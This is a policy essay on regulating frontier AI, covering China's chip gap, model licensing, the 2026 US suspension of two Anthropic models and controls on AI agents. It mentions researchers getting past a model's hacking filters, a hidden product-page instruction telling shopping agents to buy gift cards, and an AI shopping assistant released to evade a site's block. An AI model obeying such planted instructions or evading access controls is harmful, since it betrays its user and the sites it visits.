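Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much as Huawei in 2026, and that growing Chinese production will reduce this to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Huawei's chips are due to fall further behind in quality, with Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory rising from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives the gap in total computing power, which narrows from roughly 200-fold to 100-fold.

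Chinese chips are good enough for much practical AI work. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Training models on Chinese chips is harder, partly because Huawei's software is less reliable than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few years, but says they can train on domestic ones at extra cost. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

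### Have the controls slowed China?

American export controls have almost certainly left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Until then, the decision to sell or withhold Nvidia chips therefore matters more than anything Huawei can do. But Beijing has also contributed to the shortage by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia chips.

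It is harder to show that the shortage has delayed China's best models. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one DeepSeek model, which is direct evidence but only a single case. The overall lag is surprisingly short. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute would match the rival's results about 27 months later. On most measures, the best Chinese models have followed American ones by about three to seven months. By the same calculation, a four-month lag corresponds to having about 30 percent less compute.

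Several explanations could reconcile these figures. A Chinese company can devote most of its chips to one big run while its American rivals use theirs to serve customers. It can also rent chips abroad, learn from published research, or distil American models. The shortage may then mainly reduce the number of experiments and users, which general benchmarks do not measure. Chinese models might also be ahead if there were no controls. The evidence that export controls limit how much AI China can run is stronger than the evidence that they keep it from reaching a given capability.

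The evidence on chip controls poses problems for both sides of the licensing debate. Chinese companies go to great lengths to get around the controls, which is hard to explain if they are futile, as some sceptics claim. But the controls have not stopped Chinese developers from publishing models such as GLM-5.3.

### Rivals abroad

If the United States forbids its own companies to build something, foreign companies may build it first. This objection applies most strongly to limits on domestic training, because export rules restrict foreign rivals directly, and rules on who may use an American model don't stop anyone from developing a better one.

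If American developers paused and Chinese ones continued at the same pace, the general lead would disappear in a few months. Chinese developers might slow down, because some of their progress seems to depend on learning from American models and because surpassing the frontier could take more chips than following it. Nobody knows how much they would slow. A unilateral pause of a few weeks therefore risks little, but one of several years would rely on assumptions that no government is likely to accept.

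Governments could avoid this by agreeing to the same limit, but each would worry about the other cheating. Suppose that both value mutual restraint at 4 and an open race at 2, and that racing ahead while the other holds back is worth 5. Without inspections, each would gain by cheating. If inspectors catch a cheat early with probability q, and the other side then starts racing too, cheating is worth 5(1 − q) + 2q. This is less than 4 once q exceeds one third, so even mediocre inspections would deter cheating. But if leaders believe that getting ahead would bring lasting dominance, worth 20 instead of 5, inspectors must catch nearly nine cheats in ten. Whether an agreement is feasible therefore depends as much on what governments think the winner would gain as on inspection technology.

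The agreement would need a computing limit that falls as algorithms improve, and declarations of all large data centres and the chips in them. Factory records could help track new chips, but even an honest inventory would miss chips that have already been smuggled. Satellites can find sites as big as Horinger, but inspectors would have to look for smaller ones. They would also need a way to confirm that a declared site was not training a forbidden model, without seeing its owner's secrets.

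Inspections would have to be frequent and unannounced, as Rehman notes they are for nuclear sites. If all of Horinger's chips worked together at 40 percent of their maximum speed, the site could complete 10^26 operations in about five weeks, so an annual inspection could miss the whole run.

The United States and China have not got this far. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions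 made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such commitment in the written statements after the talks.

Neither president has announced a limit on training or a right to inspect data centres. The defence bill would deny China Nvidia's best chips for at least 18 months. That might give Washington something to offer in a negotiation, but it also gives Beijing a reason to build up a chip supply that no American company can track.

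## Licences for frontier models and the American restrictions of 2026

An agreement with Beijing would need satellites and inspectors, but a government can take an American company's hosted model off the market by sending a letter. The Commerce Department did so in June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order stating that it created no licensing requirement. Proposals for an actual licence are more elaborate, and many borrow from the way governments approve medicines.

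### Approving a model like a drug

In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States normally tests it on animals, then on three successively larger groups of people, and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration. The agency weighs the drug's benefits against its risks, aims to decide on an ordinary application within ten months of accepting it for review, and can withdraw its approval later. A licence for AI models would need similar steps, and most would be harder.

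A licensing law must first define which developers need a licence. A compute threshold is easy to check, but over time it stops corresponding to any particular danger. The law could instead cover every model with a dangerous ability, but nobody knows whether a model has that ability until someone tests it, so every developer with a borderline model would need at least a preliminary test.

The law also has to settle what counts as one model. Carpenter and Ezell argued that drug approval fits AI poorly, in large part because the product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed compound, but a developer may update a hosted model or its harness every few weeks. Drug regulators require new approval for major changes to a product and only a report for minor ones. An AI regulator could copy this, but the size of a change would be a poor guide to its importance, because a little extra training can remove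 a model's safeguards.

Testers would then examine what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Hacking is the easiest ability to test because, as Just Security points out, an exploit either works or doesn't. Testing whether a model can help make biological weapons is harder because nobody can run the equivalent of a final drug trial. Even in hacking, a model may fail only because the testers used a weak harness or made too few attempts.

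The regulator needs a standard for judging the results. An absolute standard would require that a model never help with certain tasks. No developer can reliably meet it today, because somebody eventually gets past every safeguard. A comparative standard would measure how much the model adds to what people can already do. Developers can meet this standard, but it loosens whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. The AI Diffusion Rule took this approach when it exempted weights less capable than the best published ones. Drug regulators rarely face this problem, because one company's dangerous drug does not make another company's dangerous drug acceptable.

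Reviews also take staff and time. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cite six model releases in a recent three-month period. At that rate, an agency would have six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and two if each took 30. A ten-month review, on the drug agency's timetable, would last longer than the lead that hosted models have had over open-weight ones.

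After approving a hosted model, a regulator could monitor it, demand stronger safeguards or suspend it. With an open-weight model, the regulator would have to make the right decision the first time.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a mandatory programme of this kind. Their bill (Roll Call, 2026) would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced models. Developers would have to take part before deploying a model or face fines of at least $1 million a day. But models wouldn't have to pass the evaluation, so the bill falls short of the ban on failing models that MacCarthy wants.

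### China's filing system

China already has something close to a licence. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people have had to assess the service's safety and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials call this a filing, but in practice a company waits for the regulator to accept the filing before a full public launch.

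The company first tests its own model. Official guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with political content, and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In samples, the model must give acceptable answers at least 90 percent of the time. It must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The regulator's provincial office then runs its own checks and passes the application to Beijing. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model needs only a simpler local registration.

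The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, or about 20 a month. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. The regulator publishes the names of approved services but not its refusals or waiting times, so outsiders cannot calculate an average delay. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, but the rules had been in force for only the last two weeks of that period. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's first application had failed for unclear reasons and that the whole process had taken months.

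These numbers weaken the claim that no government can license AI services without seriously harming its own developers, since Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier under this system. But the tests mainly cover what a chatbot may tell Chinese users, not whether it can break into a network. They also apply only to public services inside China, not to the publication of weights, which is how GLM-5.3 reached the rest of the world. China's standards are precise enough to enforce, but many of them require censorship, which supports a common fear about licensing.

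### An order that denied being a licence

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration had voluntary agreements under which CAISI tested some companies' models before release. In May it drafted an executive order to build on these agreements and invited company leaders to a signing on the 21st. It cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Trump told reporters that he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

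On 2 June Trump signed a very similar text, this time without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences. The Commerce Secretary gained a consulting role, and the government's maximum period of early access to a model fell from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no timetable for releasing the model to the public.

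Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Frazier and Rozenshtein had already quoted this sentence from the leaked May draft, although Just Security took it to be new in June. The disclaimer covers only Section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that departments have under other laws, and the Commerce Department has broad powers over exports.

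The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order did not define "covered frontier model" and provided no new money. It adds that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to join. Officials had until 1 August to work out the details.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block hacking requests. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of these filters, and the government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified a number of software flaws when the researchers used this method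 and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred foreign nationals from accessing either model without an export licence, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

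The department regularly uses such letters to tell chip exporters that sales to a particular customer require a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), said it was legally new in two ways. The department treated a model itself, not just its weights or source code, as something it could control, and it treated remote use of the model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that customers' use of software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

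Anthropic also disputed the danger. It later reported that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in these findings, but if they are right, the government suspended a commercial model over something people could do with a Chinese model it could not control.

The government did not publish its reasons, but the case for its caution is stronger than the Amazon examples alone suggest. Anthropic itself considered the model behind Fable's filters better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials who learned of one way past the filters could not know that evening whether there were worse ones. Anthropic replied that outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method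 that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. An official could reasonably have found that reassuring or insufficient, and there was no published standard for deciding which.

On 26 June a second letter let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. This wording gives other developers little idea of what to do.

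Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. A rate like this is hard to turn into a licensing standard. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It can also notice an account that keeps trying, so a regulator would have to judge the monitoring as well as the filter.

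### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI complied the next day, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

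CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched it publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

The official may have been legally right about GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had agreed to a request. But the request came less than two weeks after another department had forced OpenAI's main competitor to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had good reason to expect something similar if it refused. Critics use "de facto licence" to mean this kind of arrangement, in which a company waits for officials to be satisfied although no law requires it to. The company therefore also lacks the deadlines, written reasons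 and right of appeal that a licensing law could provide.

In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun choosing which organisations got early access to the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided this themselves. The White House again denied that it approves releases.

An official said in early August that the framework was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), but the White House did not publish it. In September a coalition from the left and right demanded its publication, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had shown the text mainly to large companies. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which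 models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The benchmark might have to stay secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to score just below the threshold, but this does not justify hiding the procedure.

On 29 September the White House unveiled another executive order and an agreement with the industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump signed the agreement with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a committee of directors to read the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The text allows that it may make sense to turn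 these steps into law "over time".

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would oversee it. The companies had already taken or promised some of its measures. The accord is voluntary, and on the day he announced it Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. Three months earlier, his administration had shut down one frontier model and delayed another. The administration still has the powers it used then, because neither the accord nor Executive Order 14409 removed them.

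### Ball's criticism and the replies

The best-known criticism of the June restrictions came from Dean Ball, who had been the main staff author of the administration's AI Action Plan. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argued that the supposedly voluntary order had created a mandatory approval system, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. Ball had an interest in the matter because he was about to join OpenAI, a move he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

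His economic argument, which Willison (2026) quotes, is that a frontier model earns back much of its enormous training cost in its first few months. Competitors then catch up and profit margins fall, so each week of delay uses up part of that short period. He adds that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved customers.

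Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and judging by Raschka's figures, its successor, Fable 5.1, appeared around 1 September. The suspension therefore took up more than a fifth of the roughly 12 weeks between the two launches. The revenue lost depends on what customers did, since many could switch to an older Claude model and return in July.

A delay hurts a company more if its rivals can keep selling in the meantime. If every American developer waits 30 days, each starts selling later but also faces its next American competitor later, which offsets much of the loss. They would still lose sales to Chinese developers, unless those developers depend on copying American releases. Ball's argument is therefore strongest against sudden orders aimed at one company and weaker against a short review that applies to all.

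Ball also predicted that the approach would break the AI industry within three to six months, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. The restrictions on both companies ended within two weeks of his essay, so the industry's survival doesn't refute his prediction.

People who welcomed federal involvement mostly shared his complaint about unclear rules but drew a different conclusion. Just Security argued that the order's classified hacking test was the foundation of a workable system, and that its main flaw was being voluntary. A voluntary system cannot bind a reckless developer or one that later changes its mind. Hawley supported the order and wanted to make its reporting and monitoring compulsory. Although Anthropic had just lost its two best models, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a law set out a fair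 and transparent process.

Frazier and Rozenshtein had made a related argument in May, when the first draft fell through. They wrote that without a settled procedure, the government would improvise its response to the next AI security scare under pressure. The events of June largely fit this prediction. An order existed by then, but officials had not yet designed its review process, and they resorted to an export law that Congress had not written for chatbots. Opponents of licensing can cite the same events as evidence of how officials behave once they have power over releases. A law could meet some of that objection with published criteria, automatic approval after a deadline, and a right of appeal to a court.

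Ball proposed regulating companies instead of individual models. In SmarterX's summary of his plan, developers would publish safety frameworks, and government-certified private auditors would check whether they followed them. This would avoid both a threshold that goes out of date and a queue before every release. But periodic audits may not stop a dangerous model in time, and few people outside the leading developers are qualified to do them. The September accord also uses outside auditors, but the government does not certify them.

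### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to go beyond licensing. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental tasks, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill had not become law by early December, when Sanders called AI a national emergency and again urged a ban.

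The headline of a 2026 article in the magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, states the main objection to the ban's drafting. Any such law faces this problem because a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence might come too late to enforce. The law therefore has to name earlier warning signs, and current systems already show some of the obvious ones. If one sign were the ability to carry out a cyberattack without human help, Kimi K3 would qualify because it succeeded once in AISI's simulated attack. Requiring success in nearly every attempt would exclude Kimi K3, but developers could then train a model to just below the limit.

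Supporters can reply that a law that also pauses advanced development is meant to affect today's developers. That is a fair answer for the most capable systems, but not for ordinary products that share a listed trait. An overbroad definition does less damage in a licensing law than in a ban, because officials can approve a harmless system that falls within it. Under a ban, the developer has to show that the definition does not apply or persuade Congress to change it.

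In November Casar named a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This narrower measure would be easier to enforce than a rule about a general level of intelligence, because it would cover an activity inside a few well-funded companies. But programmers at those companies already use AI to write code, so the law would have to distinguish an AI tool that helps a researcher from one that does the researcher's job.

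### What an American order can reach

The June letter is the clearest counterexample to the claim that nobody can control AI once the public has it. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier and described it as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, yet it announced the shutdown on the day the letter arrived. The government could act through one company that had offices in the United States and controlled access to the model, without having to find any users. The episode also shows how crude such an order can be, since a rule against foreigners cut off every American customer too.

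The letter would not have worked on a foreign open-weight model. If the Commerce Department had sent it to Moonshot about Kimi K2.7, the company could have ignored it, and users would have kept their copies either way.

The suspension could still have had some value, because in June 2026 no open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at hacking, so there was no free replacement for the abilities behind Fable's filters. GLM-5.3 came close to that level in mid-August, about six weeks after the controls ended. Keeping those abilities from foreigners for longer would have achieved less and less.

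The new review also excludes open-weight models. *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch, called this a strange place to draw the line. Anthropic corrected Fable's filters in less than three weeks, but the developer of an open-weight model could not have corrected the copies already in use. The United States therefore reviews only the models that it could still suspend after release.

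## Restricting AI agents

An agent can also run on an open-weight model that no government reviews. But an agent has more parts than a model, and different companies supply them, so a government has more places to intervene. Sceptics answer that a user can replace most of these parts with free software, which is true of the model and the program around it but much less true of a bank account.

### The parts of an agent

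Suppose a woman tells an agent to buy a pushchair for under $200. The model receives her request and a list of tools it may use, such as a web browser. It replies with a line of text naming a tool and what to do with it, such as searching a shop's site. The harness reads this line, runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model replies without naming a tool.

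To buy anything, the harness also needs credentials, such as a password, a card number or a cookie. A cookie is a string of characters that a site gives a browser after someone logs in, so that it can recognise them on the next page.

| Part | Who could need a licence or have to refuse service | If the user runs open weights and free software at home |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer or cloud company that hosts it | Nobody, because the user has a copy |
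| Harness | Its publisher, app stores, sites that share code | Nobody, once the user has downloaded it |
| Computer | The company that rents it out | Only the owner |
| Tools | Providers of online search, email or messaging | The same providers, except for tools that run offline |
| Credentials | Whoever issued them | The same issuers, who can cancel them |
| Accounts and sites | Shops, banks and other services | The same services |

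A home user can therefore avoid the first three controls, and a computer cannot reliably recognise and refuse such software. The last two still work because shops and banks check requests on their own machines. Businesses also build agents on open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company's customer service agent used Alibaba's Qwen (Fortune, 2026).

Licences for people who operate agents would be harder to enforce than driving licences, because police can see a car on the road, but nobody can see an agent on a laptop until it contacts somebody else. A compulsory off switch would also be hard to enforce, because users can delete it from software they are free to alter. Cancelling the agent's credentials works better. If the bank blocks its card and the shop ends its login session, the agent can no longer buy anything there, whatever its software does.

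### OpenClaw

In November 2025, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw, a free AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. Users send it instructions through ordinary messaging apps and can connect it to a hosted or open-weight model. It became popular in late January 2026, and by early March it had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. A star is more like a bookmark than an installation, so the number of users is uncertain.

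Chinese technology companies and several city governments promoted OpenClaw, according to MENA TECH's *China is cracking down on open-source AI agents*. In March the central government began warning its own agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing it on office devices. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), some notices told staff to report existing installations for checks and possible removal, while others banned OpenClaw from office computers and from personal phones on the company network. One source said a ban extended to the families of military personnel.

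The concern was security. OpenClaw needs broad access to a computer and can communicate with the outside world, so an attacker who tricks it may be able to steal whatever it can read. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reported that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published guidelines for using it more safely, and that the central bank issued a warning about AI in finance. Meanwhile, Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies to companies that built on OpenClaw, according to *China rushes to contain OpenClaw* (2026). Some private employers outside China also restricted it. Wired reported in February that a Meta executive had told his team to keep it off their work laptops.

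No public figures show how many copies Chinese agencies removed, or whether their staff kept using OpenClaw at home. The notices relied on an employer's power to inspect its own machines and discipline its staff. They are evidence that an organisation can restrict an agent on its own premises. Beijing did not try to remove OpenClaw from homes, so the episode does not show whether a government could.

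### Identifiers and registration

Other proposals would make agents traceable instead of trying to stop people from running them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people should be able to establish which agent did what, for whom and with what permission. It recommends giving each agent a unique identifier and credentials that cover only specified actions, expire and cannot be transferred to another agent. The developer would build the system that issues the credentials, the organisation using the agent would manage them, and cloud companies would tie them to a particular computing environment so that stolen credentials would not work elsewhere.

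*AgentDID* (2026) describes how an agent might get such an identity:

1. The person or company in control registers an identifier for the agent.
2. The agent receives a secret key for signing messages and a public key that lets anyone check the signatures.
3. The agent applies to a trusted issuer, which tests whether it really runs the model it claims to run and has the tools it lists.
4. The issuer signs credentials confirming these facts. A shop can then check the issuer's signature without knowing the agent's owner.

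These credentials show who vouched for an agent, for what, and when, but they cannot show that it will behave well. An owner could also switch the agent to another model the next day, which is why the Singapore document calls for a new check whenever the model changes.

Registration would add a public record of who is responsible for an agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares it to the checks a bank makes when a company seeks a loan. The bank looks the company up in a state register, finds out who manages it and asks them to confirm that the person applying has authority to do so. An agent has no manager to contact, so the paper proposes a registry where a bank could check the agent's credentials and trace its ownership.

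*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal for several tiers of registration for AI agents. Basic registration would only give the agent an identifier. Standard registration would also record its purpose, the data it may use, how independently it acts and who is responsible for it. In return, the responsible person or company would get some legal protection. The European Union already requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems, but an ordinary shopping agent is not among them.

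Offering benefits for registration gives honest businesses a reason to register their agents, and a record of who is responsible helps when those agents make mistakes. But someone planning fraud can run an unregistered agent.

### Telling agents from people

An unregistered agent can look like a human user to a website. It can use its owner's browser, home internet connection and login cookie, so the website receives much the same requests as when the owner shops there. Browsers normally send a line of text, the user-agent string, that identifies the software, but a program can send any text in its place.

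A site can still look for unusual behaviour, such as filling in a form too fast. Suppose 200 of a shop's 10,000 daily visitors are unregistered agents, and its detector catches 95 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of human visitors. It would flag 190 agents and 98 people, so about a third of the flagged visitors would be human. As agents learned to imitate people better, the shop would have to let more agents through or challenge more people.

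This is why sceptics expect identity checks on agents to spread to everyone. A person whom a site mistakes for an agent has to prove they are human, perhaps with a face scan or a government document. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes to avoid this by letting people keep using existing identifiers, such as an email address, and linking the agent's identity to them. This protects people's privacy, but an unregistered agent can use an email address too. A government would have to either demand stronger proof from people or accept that some agents will pass as human.

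The strength of this objection therefore depends on what an unregistered visitor may do. Most people will notice little change if a site lets anyone browse and checks identity only before a large payment, but a site that requires proof of humanity before showing a page ends anonymous reading there.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Sceptics also fear that large platforms will use such checks to admit only their own agents. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, is the main American test of who may decide which agents to admit. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.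 PPC Land reported that Amazon says it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that evaded it within 24 hours.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon could cite *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in 2016 that a platform may shut out another company even if users have willingly given that company their passwords (Jones Day, 2026). Perplexity replied that its users, not the company, were accessing Amazon. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

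On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the judges held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon and that the assistant is a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

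The ruling is narrow and might not protect an agent that runs on a company's servers and contacts a shop directly. The court accepted that the agent is the user's tool but did not decide that Amazon must admit the agent. It said that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray points to an earlier case involving hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won a similar argument about hacking law on appeal, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

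Amazon is now taking this route. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected its latest attempt to block the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts. The accusation could matter a good deal if the statement was about which computers contacted Amazon. The case is back in the district court, and Perplexity may still lose.

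Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new agent, the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent can use those details without seeing them. The block suggests a large site can recognise at least some agents that don't identify themselves, though a product with many users is easier to spot than one person's modified copy of OpenClaw. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

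Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Shops have good reasons to refuse some software. In McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman comments on the ruling and recalls Ticketmaster's successful 2007 case against RMG. Brokers had used RMG's software to buy up scarce event tickets.

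Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined, points out that Amazon's own agent, Rufus, does not compare prices across other sites. The brief warns that a site with a veto over its visitors' software could also forbid password managers and screen readers for blind people. It cites an estimate that weakening airfare comparison services costs American travellers $7.3 billion a year. EFF's argument that most of Amazon's pages are public is weaker here, because customers have to log in to buy.

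Amazon is using private contracts, so its power over agents does not depend on a government licence. But if the law made every agent identify itself, a platform could exclude its competitors much more easily. A legislature could also require a large shop to admit any registered agent on the same terms as its own. The shop could still refuse an agent that stole passwords or bought up tickets, but could not refuse one merely for comparing prices.

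### One purchase, checkpoint by checkpoint

Defenders of restriction do not have to control an agent's software if they can control what it needs from other people. Suppose the woman buying a pushchair runs OpenClaw with an open-weight model on her laptop, without a licence or registration.

1. **Model and harness.** She has already downloaded both. A law could forbid her to run them, but nobody would notice while they stayed on her laptop.
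2. **Computer.** Her laptop needs no hosting company. If she rented a server so that the agent could work overnight, the company would have her payment details and could demand proof of registration or shut the server down after a complaint.
3. **The shop's website.** The shop sees an ordinary browser on a home connection. It can ask for an agent identifier, but if it gets none it has to guess whether she is there in person.
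4. **Her account.** The agent uses her login. The shop can send a code to her phone before accepting an unusual order, or close her account if she breaks its terms. It could also offer a separate login for agents that can place orders but cannot change the delivery address.
5. **Payment.** Her bank can limit the card to $200 or ask her to approve the purchase on her phone. Suppose a dishonest seller has hidden text on a product page telling agents to buy $500 of gift cards. If the model follows the instruction, the bank declines the payment.
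6. **Delivery.** A courier needs a real address. If she had ordered wine instead, the courier could check her age at the door, whoever or whatever had placed the order.
7. **Afterwards.** The shop and the bank have records that lead to her, so she cannot easily avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

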